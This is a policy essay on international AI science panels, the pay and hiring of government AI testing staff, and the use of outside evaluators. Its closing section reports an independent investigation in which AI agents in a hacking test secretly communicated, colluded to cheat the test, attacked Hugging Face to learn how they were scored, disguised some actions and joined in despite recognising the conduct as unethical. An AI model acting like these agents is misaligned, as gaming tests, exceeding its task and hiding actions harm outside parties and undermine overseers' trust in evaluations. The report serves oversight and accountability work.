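The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the British government, supported by 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a review of the science. The government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

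Bengio has more power than most chairs. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first report, gives the chair the final decision on that report's scope, writers and wording. More than 30 people, most of whom work at universities, research institutes and non-profits, wrote the 2026 edition under lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

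Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but they don't write the report themselves. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, as well as from the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States, which took part in the Bletchley summit, is not on the list. American expertise still informed the report, because several of its writers work at American universities and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

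Specialists outside the writing team first review early drafts of the parts they know best. The writers then combine the drafts and send them to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers must consider the comments but need not accept them. This discretion protects the text from a government or company that wants to soften a finding, but it also means readers must trust Bengio's judgement about which objections were sound.

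The report makes no policy recommendations. This rule is hard to keep, because a description of which safeguards work is bound to look like advice. In the news item *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the sustainable development institute IISD wrote that the report "recommends" layering several kinds of protection. The rule probably matters most for diplomacy, because it lets a Chinese and a British nominee agree that testers often miss dangerous capabilities without agreeing on what the law should require.

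### What happens when the advisers disagree

Under the rules for the first report, Bengio and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the national nominees. If they fail, Bengio decides. Nominees who still object when they see the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee used this option in the interim report to record a concern that its tone was "excessively negative".

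Under the rules, the writers should say where experts disagree and why. For example, the 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration in AI as all plausible before 2030, drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular contributor or government. A minister can learn from it how widely experts disagree, but not always which side has the better evidence.

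The 2026 report concentrates on risks that arise from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 report covered. This gives the contributors fewer subjects to disagree about, but it may disappoint governments that worry more about biased welfare systems than about biological weapons.

Since October 2025, shorter "Key Updates" have appeared between the annual editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl justified the first by citing changes since January 2025. In one study, the best systems could complete software tasks of about 40 minutes half the time in January, and tasks of over two hours by August. The update also shows how the team treats unsettled evidence. The team reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards against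 biological and chemical misuse, although the companies could neither prove that their models posed this risk nor rule it out. A second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed in November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

The report still has no permanent host. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the British government has promised to keep this going until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host (UK government (2025)). The arrangement has worked so far, but it depends on the British government's budget and Bengio's willingness to continue.

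### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

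Selection began with an open call. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. There were more than 2,600 candidates, about 65 for each place, according to the United Nations (2026).

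The General Assembly appointed all 40 experts on the list in a single vote on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and it could not vote against that expert separately. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

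The panel's members represent only themselves, so it has two Americans despite the US government's objection. Eight members are from African countries, whereas the safety report's advisory panel has nominees from three African governments.

### The first UN report and its reception in Geneva

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. On frontier risk, the panel (2026) warns that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel also found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but could not say how large the danger is or under what conditions someone might start a pandemic.

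The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This helped 40 people finish quickly, but readers can't tell who disagreed with what. In February the British delegate had urged the panel to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish those procedures. A rule like the safety report's, with footnotes for dissenters, would be an easy improvement.

The two reports aren't independent of each other. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel also cites that report for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. These points may well be right, but the reports' agreement adds little to the evidence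 for them.

Delegations had five days to read the panel's findings before it presented them on 6 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN meeting in Geneva. Secretary-General Guterres drew attention to the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and persuasive falsehoods, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. At the report's launch, he had told governments, "Do not wait", and promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI (United Nations (2026)). Ressa was less sure that governments would respond, and asked in an interview with UN News (2026), "will its Member States move?"

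The founding resolution requires only that the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary. Governments are to negotiate "common understandings" around the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027 and receive the panel's next annual report. The Geneva meeting also took place in a difficult setting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places it in a run of summits over roughly six weeks.

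The panel is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess the science of AI regularly, but some critics think it should not exist. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called it redundant because UNESCO and ITU already work on AI, though those agencies have many other jobs. The panel's overlap with the *International AI Safety Report* is a more serious concern, though the report's narrower scope has reduced that overlap.

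### The EU panel and its power to raise an alert

The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. The Commission selects the experts and sought 60 in 2025. They must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. They help develop evaluation methods and advise on which models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously harm public health, safety or society.

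The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out what may follow:

1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to fall under the rules for systemic risk. If the experts need information from the developer for their work, they can ask the Commission to request it.
2. The panel writes the alert. It has to describe the facts and its reasons and give a contact at the company.
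3. The AI Office informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to use its powers. An alert doesn't oblige it to act.
4. The Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", which gives the company a chance to explain or cooperate.
5. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it, including members of the panel. The Commission can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
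6. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses, while AISI has no comparable power. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

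Suppose several panel members notice that a new model already on sale gives useful answers about making a pathogen when asked in Polish. They could document the failures and send an alert without waiting for an annual report. The AI Office could then ask whether the developer had tested the model in Polish and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, run its own tests.

The Act does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the public might learn of one only after the Commission took visible action against a company, and perhaps not even then. Publishing a yearly count of alerts, and of how many led to an evaluation, would show whether the system works without giving attackers useful information.

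The AI Office also needs people who can judge the alerts. In May 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties. The panel helps to fill the gap, but its members have other jobs. A long dispute with a developer would need permanent staff, whom the office must recruit on EU pay scales.

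| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| Who settles the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | The members |
| Main output | An annual report and interim updates | An annual report and thematic briefs | Advice and alerts to the AI Office |
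| Access to company information | Published material and reviewers' comments | Mainly published research | Published research, and information the Commission can demand |

### Would the climate model work for AI?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known shared assessment. Its scientists review the published research, then government representatives from 195 member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This approval makes it hard for those governments to dismiss the findings later as foreign propaganda. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the negotiation also builds relationships among officials who will meet again in other talks.

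An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. An AI assessment on that timetable would probably describe models that nobody used any more. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than 250-fold in five years, though the trend may not hold for so long.

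An annual report is much better but still falls behind. The same rates imply about three- to eightfold growth over 12 months. In October 2025, the safety report's first update put the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at about 25%. Nine months later, the UN panel put it at 88%.

Governments can also weaken a text they must approve. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Governments would be more tempted to weaken a report on AI, because the countries negotiating its wording on dangerous models would include those whose companies sell them.

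Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate assessments. The UN would run a slow, broad one that governments helped to write, while independent scientists would produce a fast annual study of advanced AI under another organisation. They warned that a purely scientific UN panel might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement.

The UN set up roughly the kind of panel they had warned against. Governments appoint its members but do not approve its text. The American vote gives the warning some support, since the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and rejected the panel. However, line-by-line approval seems unlikely to have won Washington over. It would more likely have given American officials, and those of every other government, a chance to delay the report. For frontier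 risks, a timely report that some governments dislike seems more useful than one they all approve years late.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested stricter independence, with experts who have no direct ties to industry or government. The UN panel instead includes people from industry, who know how companies work, and relies on disclosure to deal with their conflicts of interest.

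### What a panel cannot see

The biggest difference between AI and climate science is who holds the data. Governments, universities and space agencies all measure the climate, so a researcher who doubts one temperature record can usually find another. Only the developer can measure an unreleased AI model, unless it gives others access. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first safety report had no way to use classified or proprietary data.

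The safety report uses work that has not been peer reviewed, because much of the best research on AI appears outside journals. This brings in newer evidence, including companies' reports on their own models, but the writers can't repeat the tests. The UN panel, for example, cites Anthropic's own publications about Mythos when it discusses developers that hold back dangerous models. The panel can't test the model as AISI did, so it can only judge whether the published account is convincing.

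Hosting the safety report's secretariat at AISI doesn't solve this. Some of AISI's researchers may know of a test result that contradicts a published claim, but they can't share it with the writers if the developer supplied the model in confidence. As a practical compromise, AISI and CAISI could give the writers a short statement, without company names or technical details, on whether their confidential tests broadly support the draft. Readers would still have to take the statement on trust, but it could stop the panel from repeating a claim that government testers know to be wrong.

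The EU panel is the most likely to see company data, because the Commission can demand information on its behalf. But Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The panel may therefore be unable to get data on a developer's most capable internal model until its release, when some of the risk has already spread to users.

### What panels offer countries without a testing institute

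The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also says that most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These countries gain the most from a shared report. An official in a small ministry can use it to check a company's sales pitch, draft questions for a supplier or brief a minister before an international meeting. The UN panel has published its executive summary in six languages, but the full text only in English and French.

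A country that nominates someone to the safety report's advisory panel also gets someone its officials can call. The UK government asks nominees to share and promote the findings at home, according to its list of them, *International AI Safety Report*. Canada chose Mona Nemer, its chief science adviser, who already had access to ministers. Australia's government introduces Bengio and colleagues' findings on its industry department's website and names its representative, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. A professor without government contacts may find it much harder to get officials to read the report.

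The EU's AI Act lets national authorities call on members of the scientific panel to help with their own enforcement, possibly for a fee. A small member state can therefore get a specialist's help without employing one.

Global reports are weakest on local conditions. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 90% in a local language. Ten times as many requests would succeed in the local language, and a report that gave only the English figure would not show the difference. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

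Governments can find such failures without access to unreleased models. A few researchers who speak the language could test a released model on local medical questions, or on scams that target mobile money, an example the UN panel gives from East Africa. Their results would help their own ministries and give the panels evidence that developers may never have collected. To build this capacity, the UN panel suggests creating regional safety institutes and seconding technical experts to regulators. For most countries, a regional institute that tests models in local languages would be a better first investment than a small copy of AISI, because the panels already summarise what is known about the weapons risks that AISI studies.

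## How wide is the pay gap, and what can governments do about it?

Public institutes that test AI models compete with AI companies for staff. AISI and CAISI can each offer a researcher up to about $195,000 a year in cash, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company receives over $500,000, though that figure probably includes shares. Governments can narrow this gap for a few people but could hardly close it for a whole institute. Some other deterrents, such as slow clearances and limits on publishing, would cost much less to fix.

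### What the jobs pay

Most offers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026. The range covers five levels, with pay at each made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. A researcher who leads a small team earns at least £105,000, according to another AISI advertisement, *Sub Team Lead*.

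This is good pay by the standards of British public research. In October the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, advertised a salary of £96,000 to £115,000 for someone to direct a whole research theme (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). Senior managers can earn more. In July the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026).

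Most white-collar federal employees in the United States are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, which covers the Washington area, starts grade 13 at $121,785 and caps pay at $197,200. That cap is the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for top officials. The last five steps of grade 15 all pay that amount, so a specialist's pay stops rising at the sixth step.

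CAISI uses NIST's own performance-based pay system, but the range is the same. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), a February vacancy notice, lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The US Tech Force expected to pay $150,000 to $200,000, mostly at grades 13 and 14, according to Fortune (2025). The maximum for grade 14 in Washington is $187,093, so probably few recruits there will get $200,000.

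The company figure comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood that the America First Policy Institute published in March 2026. The brief cites the Anthropic page on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. Pay reported by employees at one company is a rough guide to pay across the industry.

| Employer and role | Pay per year | Equity | Employer pension contribution |
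|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff below senior leadership | £65,000–£145,000, of which £39,850–£74,605 is base salary | None | 28.97% of base salary |
| Alan Turing Institute, distinguished scientist | £96,000–£115,000 | None | Not in the salary figure |
| US General Schedule, grades 13 to 15, Washington | $121,785–$197,200 | None | Not in the salary figure |
| CAISI, research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | None | Not in the salary figure |
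| US Tech Force | $150,000–$200,000 | None from government; company recruits may keep deferred shares | Not in the salary figure |
| Anthropic, median software engineer | Over $500,000 in total | Probably in the total | Probably not in the total |

The EU AI Office has to recruit on EU pay scales, so it can't simply raise one salary to match a company's offer.

A pay package that includes shares is worth less than the same amount in cash, because the shares may fall in value and employees who leave early usually lose some of them. Shares can also make employees very rich. The Star reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and Salvador and colleagues cite a report that Meta offered as much as $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence team.

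The gap is about as wide for entry-level workers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* gives the hypothetical example of a graduate with a $145,000 offer from a mid-sized technology company who sees a Pentagon data science job paying $55,000. The federal salary is realistic, because a talented engineer without a master's degree typically can't be hired above grade 7, which pays at least $57,736 in Washington.

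Raising the pay of 100 specialists from the federal ceiling to $500,000 would cost another $30 million a year, three times CAISI's 2026 budget. Raising 100 people from the top of AISI's pay scale to the same salary would cost about £23 million, roughly a third of its annual funding. AISI would then have much less to spend on grants, computing and other staff's salaries.

### AISI's allowance and pension

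At AISI's highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the technical allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it comes to about £21,600. If it applied to the full £145,000, it would be about £42,000. A researcher comparing only salaries between AISI and another employer could easily miss this difference of £20,400 a year.

AISI's base salary probably reflects ordinary civil service pay for the grade, while the allowance reflects what the specialist could earn elsewhere. The two highest levels have the same base salary, so their pay differs only in the allowance. Keeping the allowance out of the pension limits the long-term cost to the taxpayer and lets AISI adjust the allowance without changing anyone's grade.

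AISI seems to have done this already. An October 2025 advertisement on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* page gave a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the highest level, which also adds up to £145,000. A year later the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. A new recruit at this level would get about £1,700 more in pension contributions but no more cash, although prices had risen.

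The allowance may also cause resentment. A policy adviser who turns a test result into advice for ministers may have a similar base salary to the engineer who ran the test but not receive the £70,000 allowance. Under British equal pay law, if a man and a woman do work of equal value, their employer must justify any difference in pay with a reason other than sex. Evidence of what companies pay engineers can provide that justification. AISI would need to keep that evidence up to date, especially if more men than women receive the largest allowances.

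### Ways around the federal pay scale

*How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, traces the American pay gap to a pay and classification system designed in the 1940s for clerical work. The Partnership, a non-profit that works to improve government, wants Congress to tie pay to occupations and market rates. Until that happens, agencies have to rely on exceptions to the current system.

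The simplest exception is a bonus. Agencies can give an employee awards of up to $10,000 a year and bonuses of up to 25% of salary. With OPM's approval, those limits rise to $25,000 and 50%. But pay and bonuses together cannot exceed the top rate of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in 2026. Someone earning $197,200 could therefore receive at most $55,900 extra in a year, even though 50% of their salary is $98,600.

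OPM made the $25,000 awards easier to give in September, according to *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM had also recently capped the share of civil servants who could receive the top two performance ratings. A cap like this may be fair across a large department, but in a small team of exceptional specialists, a manager might have to give some of them an ordinary rating and then persuade them to stay.

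"Critical position pay" raises the salary itself. OPM can approve salaries of up to $253,100 for posts that need exceptional skills, and the president can approve more. In 2026 President Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026). The posts are for investment professionals, engineers and lawyers who will expand supplies of minerals and other strategic goods. They do not include AI evaluators, although the law allows 800 critical-pay posts in total.

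The government can legally pay close to market rates when the president considers the work important enough. But CAISI is constrained more by its budget than by the law. Paying 25 people $400,000 each would use up all of its 2026 funding.

Congress can also exempt a group of posts from the standard pay grades. A bill that Representative Jefferson Shreve introduced in January would let the Commerce Department's export control bureau hire up to 25 outside experts for up to five years, at salaries as high as the vice president's. According to congress.wiki, a website that summarises legislation, career staff might resent the higher pay, and officials could use the posts for political appointments. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would grant a similar authority. It would protect the experts' pay for as long as they serve and keep the usual background checks,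 but neither provision would do much to stop favouritism.

Salvador and colleagues propose something similar for every agency. An agency head or chief AI officer could hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal rules on hiring and pay. The Pentagon can already hire other experts this way. NIST has its own authority to hire critical technical experts, and a Senate bill would extend it through 2035, according to congress.wiki. CAISI also brings in guest researchers and works with non-profits, ExecutiveGov reports.

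A higher salary may not make up for having to sell shares. Salvador and colleagues say that experts from industry hesitate to join government partly because they would have to sell most of their equity in private technology companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and said in May 2026 that it could soon be $900 billion. Without dilution from later share issues, a stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second.

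Tech Force recruits may be able to keep their deferred shares, but LawAI points out that ethics officials may have to review each case, and that their decision can change when the recruit's project changes. A senior engineer with valuable shares may not want to leave a company without knowing what the officials will decide.

### Hiring faster

Direct hiring speeds up recruitment but doesn't raise pay. OPM allows it for technical AI jobs through 2028, and CAISI uses it on the grounds that NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. NIST sends every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official without rating or ranking them, and veterans don't get their usual preference.

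Direct hiring saves time but is less fair. Agencies introduced ranking to prevent managers from hiring their friends, and without it a rejected candidate has little to check the decision against. AISI reports to the Civil Service Commission on how it uses its exceptions, and direct hiring would be easier to defend if CAISI did something similar.

The old classification system hinders recruitment even under direct hiring. NIST classes CAISI's research scientists as information technology specialists, so all applicants must show experience of "customer service". A degree alone doesn't qualify them, and NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. These rules are a minor nuisance for someone who already wants the job, but they make it less attractive to a researcher who is comparing it with an offer from a company.

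AISI's hiring process has up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a final interview with senior leaders. That is a lot for a candidate with other offers, although several stages test skills that a written application can't show.

### Clearance and nationality

US security clearances typically take two to six months or more for a new employee, according to LawAI. Agencies use interim clearances unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied.

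AISI avoids some of the delay by requiring different checks for different jobs. Researchers on its misuse red team can start after a criminal record check and the basic check for government staff. AISI prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, but it may be able to hire applicants of any nationality. The strategic awareness job that AISI advertised in 2025 required a higher clearance, at least two years of UK residence and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, which is more intrusive.

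This is probably the best arrangement available to an institute that needs foreign researchers. Xander Davies, who co-leads the misuse red team, is a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. If every post required years of British residence, people like Davies would not have applied. The drawback is that some of these researchers may have to miss classified meetings.

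### Research and job security

Researchers also want to know what work they will be able to do. AISI's advertisements promise early access to frontier models, "ample compute", conference funding and the chance to publish. These promises matter because researchers need a reputation built on published work to get their next job. But AISI keeps some findings confidential, and a researcher whose best result is secret may have little to show a later employer.

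CAISI's February job posting lists writing research publications among the duties. Four months later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Someone who applied because of that description could reasonably feel misled. Promising that staff may publish their methods, even if some results stay classified, would cost almost nothing and help CAISI recruit.

Some research is still easier inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, gives the examples of full-scale reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) and research that needs complete access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. Irving had once believed that nearly all the safety research worth doing belonged in the companies, but he later called this "a bad take" because there was much more room for independent work.

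Government jobs used to make up for low pay with security, but they are less secure now. New CAISI staff may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The agency can consider its own needs as well as the person's work, so an excellent evaluator could lose the job because priorities had changed. CAISI's rapid loss of directors is also unlikely to have reassured applicants.

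Something similar happened in Britain at the Alan Turing Institute. In July 2025 the technology secretary told it to close most of its research programmes and concentrate on defence and national security, according to an opinion article in UnHerd, and staff on the affected projects faced redundancy. Anyone who remembers this may doubt how secure the permanent post that the institute advertised in October 2026 is.

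### How many people does an institute need to hire?

An institute with 100 technical posts whose specialists stay for two years on average would need 50 recruits a year to keep every post filled. If they stayed for three years, it would need about 33.

Hiring takes time, so some posts will always be empty. If the average stay is *s* years and the average vacancy lasts *v* years, the share of posts filled at any time is *s* ÷ (*s* + *v*). With two-year stays and six-month vacancies, that is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. The table uses hypothetical figures. Its last column leaves out everyone in their first six months, when they may still be learning the job or waiting for a clearance.

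| Average stay | Average vacancy | People at work | Hires per year | People past their first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 years | None | 100 | 33 | 83 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 years | 6 months | 86 | 29 | 71 |
| 2 years | 3 months | 89 | 44 | 67 |

Longer vacancies reduce the number of hires only because fewer people are there to leave. If vacancies last six months and people stay two years, the institute would need 125 posts to keep 100 people at work, and it would still have to hire 50 people a year.

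Halving the vacancies gives the institute more staff than keeping people for an extra year does (89 compared with 86), but fewer experienced staff (67 compared with 71). An institute that needs extra staff quickly should speed up its hiring first, while one whose work depends on clearances or long training has more reason to persuade people to stay.

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a turnover rate, so it is hard to say which of these cases is closest to either. AISI's growth from about 30 technical staff to over 100 doesn't show how many left. Its list of vacancies doesn't help much either, because four of the eight entries on the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* page in October 2026, including one for research directors, only invited expressions of interest.

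The Pentagon has no comprehensive data on which of its AI specialists leave or why, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Partnership for Public Service notes that nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team that built technology for urgent military problems, resigned in April 2025. This case shows that an agency can lose its technical knowledge within a month, though it doesn't indicate how high turnover normally is.

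AISI and CAISI could each publish, without identifying anyone, how many people left during the year, how long they had stayed and how many candidates turned down an offer mainly because of pay. Ministers and members of Congress would then be much better able to decide whether to spend money on salaries or on faster clearances.

### Does pay decide the matter?

The strongest evidence that pay matters comes from recruiters, because they see the candidates who say no and the government usually doesn't. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, interviewed private-sector recruiting experts, who agreed emphatically that federal pay was too low. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that one of them said their company paid software engineers more than the law allowed any grade 15 federal employee or senior executive to earn.

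Some researchers join government despite the lower pay. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes leaving Google DeepMind because technical work close to policy was short of senior researchers. Irving asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. Irving was also relieved to leave safety research that might speed up AI progress as a side effect. About two years later, Irving called AISI a favourite job and praised the colleagues and the access to senior decision-makers.

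Irving then left AISI for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit research organisation. A higher salary would probably not have changed that decision. Irving also wrote that working in government had become easier because good results had earned AISI more freedom.

But Irving's first essay appeared on AISI's own website and was partly meant to attract recruits. Researchers who turned AISI down for a better salary have no reason to publish an essay explaining why. Many of the people in these stories had worked at leading AI companies, where they may have saved enough to accept less for a few years. Hogarth called selling the Anthropic stake "expensive" and mentioned having a mortgage. A 26-year-old with student loans and no savings may care as much about the work and still be unable to afford the lower salary.

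Tech Force, which has 1,000 places, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Salvador and colleagues. Many technologists will evidently consider a government salary. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most of these people would not have the experience to judge a frontier model.

Most plausibly, the mission gets researchers interested, while pay limits who can accept and how long they stay. The work is enough to attract many good people at current salaries if the government hires them quickly and lets them publish. Pay probably matters most for the few jobs that need recent experience of training frontier models, because those candidates have the most to give up. Raising the salaries for ten of these jobs from $197,200 to $400,000 would cost CAISI about $2 million a year, a fifth of its 2026 budget. That would be a lot for ten people, and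 some of their colleagues would resent it, but it is a much more realistic request to Congress than matching the companies' pay for everyone.

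## Can a government rely on outside evaluators instead of its own staff?

A government that can't afford to employ AI specialists can pay an organisation that employs them, or leave AI companies to hire assessors themselves. Outside evaluators can do much of the testing, sometimes faster than officials could. But the government still needs some experts of its own, because someone working for the public has to decide which questions the evaluators should answer and judge their answers.

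### What outsiders offer

Outside evaluators can pay more than the civil service and employ foreign researchers who would wait months for a security clearance or never get one. They can also share scarce specialists among governments. If three governments each need a specialist in biological testing for four months a year, an evaluator that works for all three can offer that person a full-time job, which none of the governments could do alone.

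Outside evaluators' biggest advantage in a crisis is speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, and its team started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out four weeks later. An agency that began recruiting on 29 July would probably not have hired anyone by then.

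### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face earlier that month. OpenAI made the agreement with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and no government was a party to it. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, equal to 4% of CAISI's budget for 2026.

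The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted the gaps in an early version of their report, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search.

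Each agent was supposed to be working alone on a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. A fault in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to pass anyway. They had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). They kept going because they expected the scoring system to check how they had got their answers, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

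OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Better protection for the answers would deal with theft, but agents trying to learn how they are judged have a reason to attack the scoring system or the records that testers rely on. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the group.

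The seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned repairs were adequate, which are probably the first things a minister would ask. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private report to the company had more than 100. Apart from what the report marks as redacted, METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

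METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

The team had far too much material to read, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had lied. A government team would have faced the same problem without many more people or much more time.

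Any government could learn from the published report that agents meant to be isolated may cooperate, and that testers need to protect their scoring systems and records. What officials did with these findings is less clear. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. The government could still hire METR under such a law, but officials would set the questions.

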